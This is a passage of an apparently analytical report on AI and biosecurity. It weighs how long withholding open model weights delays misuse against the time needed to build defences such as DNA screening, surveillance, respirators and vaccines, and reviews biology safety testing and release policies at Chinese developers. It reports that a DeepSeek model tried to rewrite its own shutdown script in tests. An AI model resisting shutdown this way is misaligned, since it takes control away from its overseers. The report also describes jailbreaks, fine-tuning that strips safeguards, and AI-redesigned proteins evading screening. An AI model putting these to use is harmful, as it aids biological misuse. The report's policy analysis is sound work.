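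The new US policy on synthetic DNA takes effect in phases over 340 days, which is longer than any delay that withholding a model is likely to provide. Enforcement could slip further because NIST has to do most of the work and, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, the government did not give it enough money. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the change as real progress but said NIST had a great deal to do in a short time. The White House had already missed the deadline for writing the policy by 15 months.

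Even if fully enforced, the policy will not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although some suppliers may choose to screen everyone. It applies only in the United States and leaves out benchtop machines already in use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but warns that people could get round it because sequences below a minimum length are not screened.

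### How much coverage is enough?

IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, and thinks this could be enough if attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen. As an invented example, suppose four in five suppliers screen perfectly and an attacker needs orders from three suppliers chosen at random. The attacker's chance of avoiding screening on all three orders is 0.2³, or about 1%. If the attacker knows which suppliers do not screen and can order only from them, the chance is 100%.

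The industry is further from this target than its share of screened capacity may suggest. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* cites a 2017 estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which screen voluntarily, had about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. IFP's figure counts suppliers instead, and a few large companies could hold most of the capacity while many small ones do not screen at all. IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough coverage.

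A law could reach the remaining suppliers. In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which went to the Senate commerce committee. It would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Cotton's office. The House has its own bill.

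Mandatory screening has been slow to arrive despite little organised opposition. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). But the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined bill early and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. If the bill passed in March 2027, the rules could arrive as late as March 2028, and suppliers would then need time to comply.

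The European Union is also some way from enforcing screening. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that includes checks on sales of risky genetic sequences. The European Parliament and member governments must agree on the law before it can take effect, and reaching agreement commonly takes more than a year. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests a quicker route. If foreign suppliers have to screen to sell in the United States, many might do so without waiting for their own governments or a treaty.

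Suppliers can improve screening software much faster than governments can require its use. In October 2025, researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade screening in computer tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, screening companies had released fixes before the research was published. Each fix helps only at suppliers that install it, and new design tools will make more fixes necessary.

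### Finding an outbreak early

Most disease surveillance looks for known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up an unfamiliar or engineered virus. Laboratories can apply it to wastewater, which covers a whole city, or to swabs from patients, which contain more of the virus but come only from people who seek care.

Suppose infections double every week and a wastewater programme detects a new virus once one person in 1,000 is infected. If ten times as much sequencing lowers that threshold to one in 10,000, officials get the warning 3.3 weeks earlier (log₂ 10). Getting results one week after sampling instead of two would give them another week.

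An existing surveillance programme can improve within months by buying more sequencing and hiring analysts. A national system takes longer to build. The United States began its national wastewater programme in September 2020, but built it around tests for particular pathogens. In November 2024, British officials announced that they would extend rapid sequencing of respiratory samples from one London hospital to as many as 30.

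Officials also have to combine the results and act on them. A think-tank report carried by The Republic of Agora (2026) urges the US government to make the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention responsible for integrating surveillance data from different federal departments. The government could assign that responsibility in a few months, but getting the departments' data systems to work together would probably take years. Even then, an early warning would save few lives without masks, tests or treatments.

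### Respirators and far-ultraviolet light

Reusable respirators have a rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters. They protect against airborne germs, including unidentified ones, and one respirator can last through an outbreak that would use up hundreds of disposable masks. Factories already make them for industry, so the next step is to buy, store and distribute them.

Respirator production during the Covid-19 pandemic gives some idea of how long defences take to build. In March 2020 the US health department said it intended to buy 500 million disposable N95 respirators over 18 months. 3M had doubled its worldwide production in about two months by using spare capacity, and planned to roughly double it again over the next 12 months with new equipment. Only orders large enough to need new factories would therefore take longer to fill than the delay gained by withholding weights.

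Suppose a country wants respirators for 20 million essential workers and can buy two million a month. A four-month delay lets it equip eight million workers before the weights appear, and an eight-month delay lets it equip 16 million. A government has little excuse for waiting to buy them, because the stockpile would also help in a natural pandemic. The obstacles are the expense and the lack of any benefit until there is an emergency.

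Far-ultraviolet lamps disinfect the air while people are in the room. They usually emit light with a wavelength of 222 nanometres, which kills microbes but barely penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes. Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported in 2022 that such lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98% while the researchers kept spraying in more. A ventilation system would have to replace the room's air about 184 times an hour to match this, compared with a common target of 12 times an hour for hospital isolation rooms.

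A chamber test does not show how many infections the lamps would prevent in offices or schools, whose occupants also catch diseases at home and on buses. To measure this, researchers need to run field trials through at least one winter. They also need better evidence on long-term safety and on the ozone the lamps produce. Builders would then need installation standards, and manufacturers would need enough orders to expand. A few months could be enough to equip some hospitals or run part of a trial, but protecting most public buildings would take years.

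### Vaccines and the 100 Days Mission

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020. Moderna gave its experimental vaccine to the first volunteer 65 days later. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared. A year later, a little over half of the world's people had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine.

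In 2021 the British government, then chairing the G7, proposed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic threat. A vaccine counts as ready once a regulator has authorised it and factories are prepared to make it at scale. If infections doubled every two weeks without interruption, they would multiply about 140-fold in 100 days and ten-million-fold in 326 days, the time a vaccine would take on the Covid-19 schedule. In practice, the epidemic would have run through the population long before that vaccine arrived.

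Trials are the hardest part to shorten. Pfizer's main Covid-19 vaccine trial began on 27 July 2020 and produced its final results on 18 November, 114 days later. That is longer than the 100 Days Mission allows for the whole process, so the mission depends on work done before an outbreak. Scientists would develop and test prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses, so regulators would need less new evidence for the final version.

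Developing a vaccine before an outbreak can save a great deal of time. Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus on 27 September 2024 and began vaccinating health workers nine days later, as part of a trial. It could start that quickly because the Sabin Vaccine Institute had spent years developing a vaccine for the virus. No one could prepare a candidate in this way for a pathogen that an attacker had deliberately made unfamiliar.

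The 100 days start when someone recognises the threat, so withholding a model does not shorten the response. It gives scientists a few more months to prepare, a small part of the time needed for a programme covering many virus families. Governments can also undo preparations. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million that used mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's and Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccines.

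### What three to eight months can complete

The table assumes that work starts or continues at a realistic pace in December 2026. The screening times come from official schedules and proposed legislation, while those for detection, far-ultraviolet light and vaccines are rough judgements.

| Defence | Next step and likely time | Main obstacle | In 3–8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on closed services | New or stronger classifier: under 4 months | Blocks some honest research | Can complete |
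| Updates to screening software | Fix for a known weakness: months | Funding and installation | Can complete |
| Filtering of training data | One developer's next model: about 6–12 months | Errors appear late; rivals may not filter | Can complete in some cases |
| US screening policy for federal grantees | Full force: October 2027 | NIST's workload and budget | Can advance |
| Reusable respirators | First large purchases: months; full stockpile: 1–2 years | Money | Can advance |
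| Sequencing of wastewater and patient samples | More samples at existing sites: months; national system: years | Money and separate data systems | Can advance |
| Tamper-resistant safeguards | No known date | Unsolved research problem | Can advance |
| US screening law for all buyers | Rules about a year after a law passes | Congress | Needs years |
| EU screening law | Adoption, then time to comply | Agreement among EU institutions | Needs years |
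| Far-ultraviolet light in public buildings | Field trials: 1–2 years, then installation | Evidence, standards and cost | Needs years |
| Vaccines within 100 days | Prototypes for many virus families: years | Trials and unstable funding | Needs years |

Some useful work does not appear in the table because it needs no new technology or law. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) lists seven priorities, including paying people to find flaws in safeguards and enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment. An agency with staff and money could make progress on either within months.

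### Are a few months worth having?

One view is that a four-month delay hardly matters, because the defences that would do most to contain a pandemic, such as fast vaccines and clean indoor air, take years to build. The delay would cover perhaps a tenth of that work, and in the meantime users would lose the benefits of an open model. In July 2026, for example, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former US officials and other experts, added AI to a biodefence technology programme it had first proposed in 2021 (*AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, 2026). It was still calling on the government to invest in disease surveillance, diagnostics and treatments.

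Supporters of delay reply that a delay can be useful even when it is much shorter than the whole programme. If NSTM-6 comes fully into force on schedule, an open model published in December 2026 would be available for ten months before then. Holding the model back for six months would reduce that to four months. Each month of delay also gives a government time to buy more respirators or sequence more samples, if the work is already under way. This applies the exposure-window argument from the harm models to defences that have a set date or progress at a steady rate.

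Anthropic raised its biological safeguards in May 2025 and OpenAI followed in July. Governments then had reason to think that the best closed models might soon help novices make a biological weapon. By December 2026, governments had had about a year and a half to build defences, at least twice as long as the delay from withholding one model. Their progress in that time is therefore a test of what they could build during such a delay.

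Companies used the time better than governments did. Closed developers ran filters, found people misusing their services and corrected weaknesses. Screening companies fixed the flaw that AI-redesigned proteins had exposed. The US government wrote a stronger screening policy but postponed a stricter standard from October 2026 to October 2027, a longer delay than any time that withholding a model could plausibly gain. In July 2026 the government also issued a policy on high-risk biological research that calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Congress had not passed a screening law, and the cancellation of vaccine projects set defences back.

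This record counts against the claim that governments could finish setting up screening in the months gained by withholding a model's weights. They might finish the last stage of a policy already in force in that time, but the previous stages took years. The AI companies' warning did not noticeably speed up the official timetable either. The government missed its August 2025 deadline after Anthropic had raised its safeguards.

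The record of these programmes is weaker evidence about what governments could do if they treated the delay as a deadline. Nobody told governments in May 2025 when an open model would reach the same level, and most of the programmes had other purposes and other causes of delay. Covid-19 vaccines arrived in under a year because governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. A warning about an AI model is unlikely to produce the same urgency, since the harm would still be hypothetical, but some of the same methods would work on a smaller scale. A government could sign contracts in advance for respirators and extra sequencing that take effect when a closed developer reports that its model has crossed a biological threshold. Deliveries would then start in the first month of the delay, which the government would otherwise spend drafting a plan.

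## Biosecurity testing and safeguards at Chinese open-weight developers

OpenAI and Anthropic say when they start treating a model as biologically dangerous, so a government can tie its preparations to their announcements. It is harder for a government to learn when an open-weight model reaches the same level. The release of such a model ends the delay gained by withholding weights, and it will probably come from a Chinese company. Chinese developers have published few biology tests of their models, and outsiders have found that several of these models answer sensitive biology questions more readily than American closed models do.

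### One model family in 37

RAND's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) argues that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to published weights. It proposes four approaches for open-weight models and uses them as criteria to review 37 model families, including Western ones, released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

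The criteria are not specific to biology, so a model family that met none of them may still have had some biology testing. But planners cannot assume that a new open-weight model will come with a useful safety evaluation, whichever country it comes from.

### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek published its fullest safety evaluation in *Nature* in September 2025, in a peer-reviewed paper on R1. The company's researchers rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about level with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and higher when a separate filter checked the conversation. They acknowledged that users can bypass R1's refusals, that its stronger reasoning then makes harmful plans more workable, and that further training can weaken its protections. Tse and colleagues cite the paper's peer review as an example of good practice.

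The evaluation mostly measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers, which shows little about how much the model could help someone in a laboratory. The paper also came out eight months after the weights, too late for outside reviewers to object before release.

DeepSeek published less about V3.2, which it released in December 2025. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim points out that the model's system card does not mention any safety testing before release. He thinks V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argues that a developer has to find out before releasing a model whether it has crossed a dangerous threshold. He acknowledges that DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private.

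### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI reported how Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and several other Chinese and American models responded to a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered a smaller share than the other Chinese models but a much larger share than the American models, and its answers had more relevant detail than theirs. CAISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its refusals, but these often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Z.ai had not reported any safeguard results of its own.

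CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the detail was correct. A model that gave detailed but wrong answers would therefore look more dangerous than one that gave short, correct ones.

In the comparison, the American models also ran with the separate filters used in their public versions, while the Chinese models had only the refusals they had learned in training, so some of the gap may come from the filters. It is still the relevant comparison for misuse, because people who use Claude encounter Anthropic's filters and people who run GLM-5.2 themselves encounter none.

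The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests, so the refusal rate seems to depend heavily on which questions the tester asks.

### Moonshot's attention to hacking

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service in July 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. It wrote in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the wait was for technical preparation with hosting companies and open-source developers.

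Moonshot took visible precautions with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks. K3.1 Pro then scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than the previous Kimi model. Nobody has independently verified these figures.

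That account describes precautions against hacking but none against biological misuse. If Moonshot took no biological precautions, the reason was probably its priorities rather than a lack of skill, since a developer can filter hazardous biology data in much the same way.

Outside evaluations of Kimi have also focused on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI jointly examined K3 and found that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evidence on biology is weaker, since Mindgard, an AI security company, got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons but did not establish whether their information would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

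### What Tencent reported about Hy4

Of the six main Chinese developers, Tencent has made the most specific public claim about biology. According to Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, Tencent said when it released Hy4 on 4 November 2026 that it had tested the model and found it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier to carry out. Tencent offered Hy4 as a service first and promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety testing.

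UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* reports that Hy4 has extensive knowledge of biology but is weaker than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments. That weakness is more reassuring about experts designing new agents than about novices, who mainly need clear instructions and help with mistakes. Tencent's broader claim also covers novices, but outsiders need the company's scores and methods to check it.

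Tencent had already released a preview of Hy4 in August, at least two months before it announced its biology findings, with 770 billion weights available for anyone to download. In the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, the company wrote that "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks". It was referring to ordinary faults such as overlong reasoning, but the same policy is risky when a model may have dangerous capabilities. The sections listed in the card cover performance, known limitations, deployment and licensing, but not safety, though Tencent may still have tested the preview.

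If Tencent is right about Hy4, publishing its weights would not end the delay in novices getting a model that helps them make a weapon, even if Hy4 is close to the frontier in other ways.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's green, yellow and red zones

The most systematic Chinese biology tests come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework. The framework sets "red lines", which are outcomes nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

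Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) applies these zones to 18 models. In biology, the researchers tested the models' ability to find errors in laboratory protocols, their knowledge of hazardous biology, and whether they refused inappropriate requests. No model crossed a red line in any area assessed, but the researchers could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. They said they would need detailed threat modelling to go further.

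Most of the 18 models, meaning at least ten, might have been in the yellow zone. Only eight of the 18 were Chinese, so at least two of those that might have been in the yellow zone were Western.

Thirteen of the 18 models were already open-weight. If any of them belonged in the yellow zone, it was too late for the controlled deployment the framework calls for.

This study is also one of the few sources on Alibaba's models. It covers six versions of Qwen, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek models. A month later, OpenAI included another Qwen model in its comparison with gpt-oss. All of these models predate the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

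In version 1.5 of the study, released in February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, a Tencent model and two Alibaba models, one of them closed. They updated their assessments of five areas of risk, including hacking and deception, but not biology. The biology results therefore still date from July 2025 and concern models about a year older than GLM-5.2. Neither version included a Xiaomi model, so neither helps in judging whether Xiaomi's open-weight models would be useful to someone attempting a biological attack.

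### Z.ai's rules for open weights

In July 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a second version of their framework. Like the first, it often assumes that the developer controls access to the model after release. In November, Tse and colleagues adapted the second version for open weights in the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI.

Under their version, a developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model only if the risk would remain acceptable with its safeguards removed. The developer can release a yellow-zone model in stages, give vetted researchers access, or offer it as a service while deciding whether to publish the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer must suspend its release. If the developer discovers the danger only after publishing the weights, it is too late to suspend release, and the rest of society has to respond.

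The framework goes beyond what Z.ai is known to have done for GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test what a model can do after an attacker has retrained it. They also want outside auditors to have full access to the weights, and developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 five months before the framework appeared, so its next major release will be the fairer test of its commitment.

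The framework could weaken biology testing because it ties the amount of testing to a model's position relative to the closed frontier. Tse and colleagues call for the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit if a model exceeds the frontier, but only simplified checks if it is well below. Suppose the best closed models crossed a biological threshold a year ago and a new open model is eight months behind them. Its developer could argue for a light check, even though the model may be the first open one to cross that threshold. The framework's zones provide some protection because the red and yellow lines do not move with the frontier, but a developer needs good tests to know which zone a model is in.

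### The service, the download and the altered copy

Evaluators can test an open-weight model through the developer's service, as downloaded weights, or after someone deliberately alters it. These tests can give very different results, as DeepSeek's researchers showed when they rated R1 with and without its filter. The table, based on Tse and colleagues' account, shows which protections remain after download.

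| Protection | On the developer's service | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous data removed before training | Works | Still works, though a user can supply the missing facts |
| Trained refusals | Work | Work until someone retrains the model |
| Filters on questions and answers | Work | Absent unless the new operator adds them |
| Identity checks, monitoring and bans | Work | Absent unless a hosting company imposes them |

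An evaluator who tests a model only through its developer's service may credit the model with a filter that an attacker running the downloaded weights won't encounter. CAISI tested the downloaded weights instead, and it warns that tests through Z.ai's service could give different results, especially on safeguards.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot's service with the model's official weights. He tested the service with its filter on and the model's step-by-step reasoning enabled, and the weights on another company's machines with no filter and the reasoning turned off. This kind of comparison is useful, but the filter and the reasoning setting both changed, so it cannot show how much of any difference came from the filter.

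Even a test of the downloaded weights can underestimate the danger. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. CAISI did not test altered models and regards its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs a biology test of an altered copy, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

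### Untested, unpublished or a low priority

Chinese developers may publish few biology test results because they have not run the tests, because they keep the results private, or because their government has asked them to focus on other dangers. The evidence supports each explanation for at least some developers.

DeepSeek may well not have tested V3.2 for biological risk, but it has published nothing that would rule out private tests. Inability to test is a less convincing explanation, because Tencent says it has tested biology, and other Chinese organisations could have copied a method that Shanghai AI Laboratory had in July 2025. A full worst-case test costs more, but a developer that can train a frontier-scale model can afford to ask it a few hundred biology questions.

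Direct evidence shows that some Chinese safety testing stays out of public view. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the work of CAICT, a Chinese government research institute that tests models with an industry alliance. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. Its tests have found high risks, but it has anonymised most of the reported results, so outsiders often cannot tell which model posed them. The tests cover safety and security broadly, so they do not establish that anyone checked whether these models could help with biological weapons.

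Regulation probably affects what developers test first. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public and concentrate on prohibited content, discrimination and privacy. A company can comply by filtering its public service and still publish unfiltered weights. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malware or helps find software flaws, according to The Indian Express. Moonshot announced its limits on hacking ability about a week later. The timing is consistent with Moonshot responding to official priorities, although it must have filtered the training data well before the proposal appeared.

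Chinese standards bodies have also begun to address open weights. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, recommends but does not require that model providers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses.

No single explanation fits every company. Official priorities best explain why Moonshot has described precautions against hacking but apparently none for biology. It is still unclear whether DeepSeek skips biological tests or runs them without publishing the results. A company that tests privately might notice a dangerous biological capability and hold its model back, which would lengthen the delay gained by withholding frontier weights elsewhere. If a company does not test, the first warning will probably come from outsiders after release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was published 22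 days after the weights appeared, and its finding on GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after Z.ai published that model, by which time anyone who wanted a copy could have downloaded one.

ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asks whether Beijing has any mechanism to catch a highly capable model before a company publishes it. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example of caution, but it was about hacking rather than biological misuse, and it looks like the company's own decision.

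### How Western open-weight developers compare

Limited testing is also common among Western developers of open-weight models. At least 36 of the 37 model families in RAND's review fell short of its criteria, and in SecureBio's survey of safeguards, even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. Mistral's refusal rate for Large 4 applies only to the unaltered model.

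OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is the main exception, and no Chinese developer appears to have published anything comparable. OpenAI had advantages that most open-weight developers lack, including closed models to compare with gpt-oss and a team already working on biological risk. One thorough study by a company that mainly sells closed models is not evidence that Western open-weight developers as a group do better.

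MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones. The review would therefore not cover open-weight models from American companies such as Meta and Reflection AI, or Chinese ones that American firms use.

The European Union asks more of developers. According to Tse and colleagues, its code of practice requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those with open licences, to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. A company that substantially modifies such a model can become subject to the same duties, which gives legitimate businesses a reason to test the versions they sell.

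## Whether Chinese developers will keep releasing their best models

The estimate of four to eight months assumes that rivals keep releasing weights, and the most important of them are Chinese. If they stopped, withholding weights elsewhere would delay open access for longer. In 2026, Chinese companies released the strongest open-weight models, but several also weakened or withheld some of their models. In December, DeepSeek stated the conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights.

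### Speeches and releases

Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against security in AI. In a speech on AI in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said he would "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and some observers took this to mean that China would publish models whatever the risk. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster argues that they read too much into one line. Xi's next point was about security and control, and he ended by asking for better safeguards against losing control of AI. The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed.

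The releases the Chinese government has allowed are better evidence than Xi's remarks. Webster notes that the government could have stopped any Chinese company from publishing weights, so it evidently did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Z.ai then published GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, took the firmest position for openness. According to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, he told investors in July that open source was an unshakeable principle, that even the strongest models would be open, and that he saw no advantage in closed ones. His exact wording is uncertain because the account comes from Russian retellings of the meeting. Five months later, his company published a policy that makes the promise conditional.

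### What Chinese developers have held back

Alibaba has switched more than once between publishing and withholding the weights of its best models. Earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a service. With Qwen 3.8 it resumed publishing the weights of its top models, Webster reports, and sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that host them. By November it had launched a newer flagship Qwen without releasing its weights, according to Ding and Anderson. Tencent's Hy4, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the new Qwen all had reduced ability to attack computer systems.

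These launches came after China's Ministry of Commerce announced a draft ban in October 2026 on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict overseas use of language models that the government considers "world-leading". Anyone abroad can download published weights, so an export rule would presumably have to cover them. If it did, China's best models would be the most likely to stay closed.

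In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) had already described the government as moving towards such a system. Companies would publish basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones for use inside China.

TC260, the national standards committee, issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September. It warns for the first time that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist being shut down, according to the Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The second version, from September 2025, already covered the misuse of AI for biological and other weapons and the spread of open models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The frameworks are guidance, so a company can publish a model without following them.

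Most of the concrete measures are about hacking.

| Measure | Hacking | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Company removed training material | No precaution reported |
| Tencent's Hy4 | Company reduced the model's abilities | Company says it tested the model and found no meaningful help |
| Alibaba's latest flagship Qwen | Reduced abilities | No precaution reported |
| Commerce Ministry's draft export ban | Main subject | No provision reported |
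| DeepSeek's December policy | One of four risk areas | Shares a risk area with chemical weapons |

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the hacking ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach the point where people could do real harm with them. But for now, a company could satisfy the government's stated priorities and still publish a model that gives novices dangerous help in biology.

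### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek's "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The company still favours open weights and frames the question as how, and on what conditions, to release each model. It will approve the online service and the weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so it could sell access to a model while withholding its weights.

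DeepSeek says it will test without filters every model it intends to publish, removing the ones that protect its online service (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This is the right way to run a biology test on a downloadable model. In tests that Concordia AI reported about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

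DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and gives it a level from L1 to L3. According to Exame (2026), DeepSeek does this separately for each risk area, so a model that is unremarkable overall could still reach the top level in biology.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
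| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety tests | No committee approval required |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis and strict risk reduction; DeepSeek also considers a staged release | Ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis must show a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally | Ethics committee |

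The safety margin is the gap between the red line and the risk that remains after precautions. If the margin is too small, DeepSeek can postpone the release, release a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and teams such as security, law, policy and product. They can invite outside experts when they think it necessary. DeepSeek's own staff therefore make the decision. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

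Outsiders will find DeepSeek's policy hard to check. The company says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing, and it has not promised to publish the safety margins it records. Chinese developers have rarely published such results. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The policy may partly formalise work that DeepSeek was already doing in private. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited an unnamed source who described internal tests for these risks.

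### Levels that move with other developers

DeepSeek defines its levels by comparison, so other developers' actions affect how strictly it reviews its own models. The consequences below are inferences from the levels, and DeepSeek has not announced them.

Suppose the best closed model scores 80 on a biology test, the best open-weight model scores 70, and DeepSeek's new model scores 68. DeepSeek's model is at L1 and needs no committee approval. If Moonshot and Z.ai had withheld their latest models, the best open-weight score might be only 65, and the same DeepSeek model would be at L2. More of DeepSeek's models therefore face stricter review when other open-weight developers withhold theirs.

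Advances in closed models raise the score needed to reach the top level. A DeepSeek model that scored 81 would be at L3. If a closed developer then released a model that scored 86, the DeepSeek model would drop to L2, although it would help an attacker as much as before.

A company that trails the closed frontier in biology by several months will therefore never reach L3 in that field. Suppose a closed model first becomes able to coach novices in January and DeepSeek matches it in June. By then the best closed models will probably have improved, so DeepSeek's model will be at L2. The committee could still refuse to publish it if it judged the risk unacceptable in the red-line analysis, but the stricter rule for L3 would not apply. The L3 rule could keep the lag from disappearing, but it does little to lengthen a lag of six months.

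The policy might be stricter in biology because of how DeepSeek measures the closed frontier. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will compare its models with closed models available to it through their developers' services. Many of those closed models refuse dangerous biology questions. If DeepSeek counted refusals as failures, the closed models would score lower and more of its own models would reach L3. The comparison might also exclude closed models with restricted access, such as Mythos Preview.

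### Commercial and safety reasons to close a model

Alibaba and the start-ups have different commercial incentives. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it can serve its models to many customers itself and sell them other services. Webster thinks this is the most likely reason Alibaba kept the best Qwen 3.6 closed. Start-ups such as Moonshot have too few chips to serve everyone who wants their models, and publishing weights wins them attention, investors and staff.

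Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders put China about two years behind the United States in computing power, and they describe support for open weights as a deliberate response to that gap. American limits on chip exports may therefore slow Chinese developers and give them a reason to keep publishing their weights. A start-up that obtained enough chips to serve its own customers would have the same reason as Alibaba to close its models.

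A company also risks losing customers if it is the only one to close its models. Inc. Russia points out that businesses that keep confidential data on their own machines could switch from DeepSeek to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Licences that give the developer a share of hosting revenue let it earn money without closing its models. But *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) says it is uncertain whether open-weight business strategies are viable in the long term, and warns that government support may not last.

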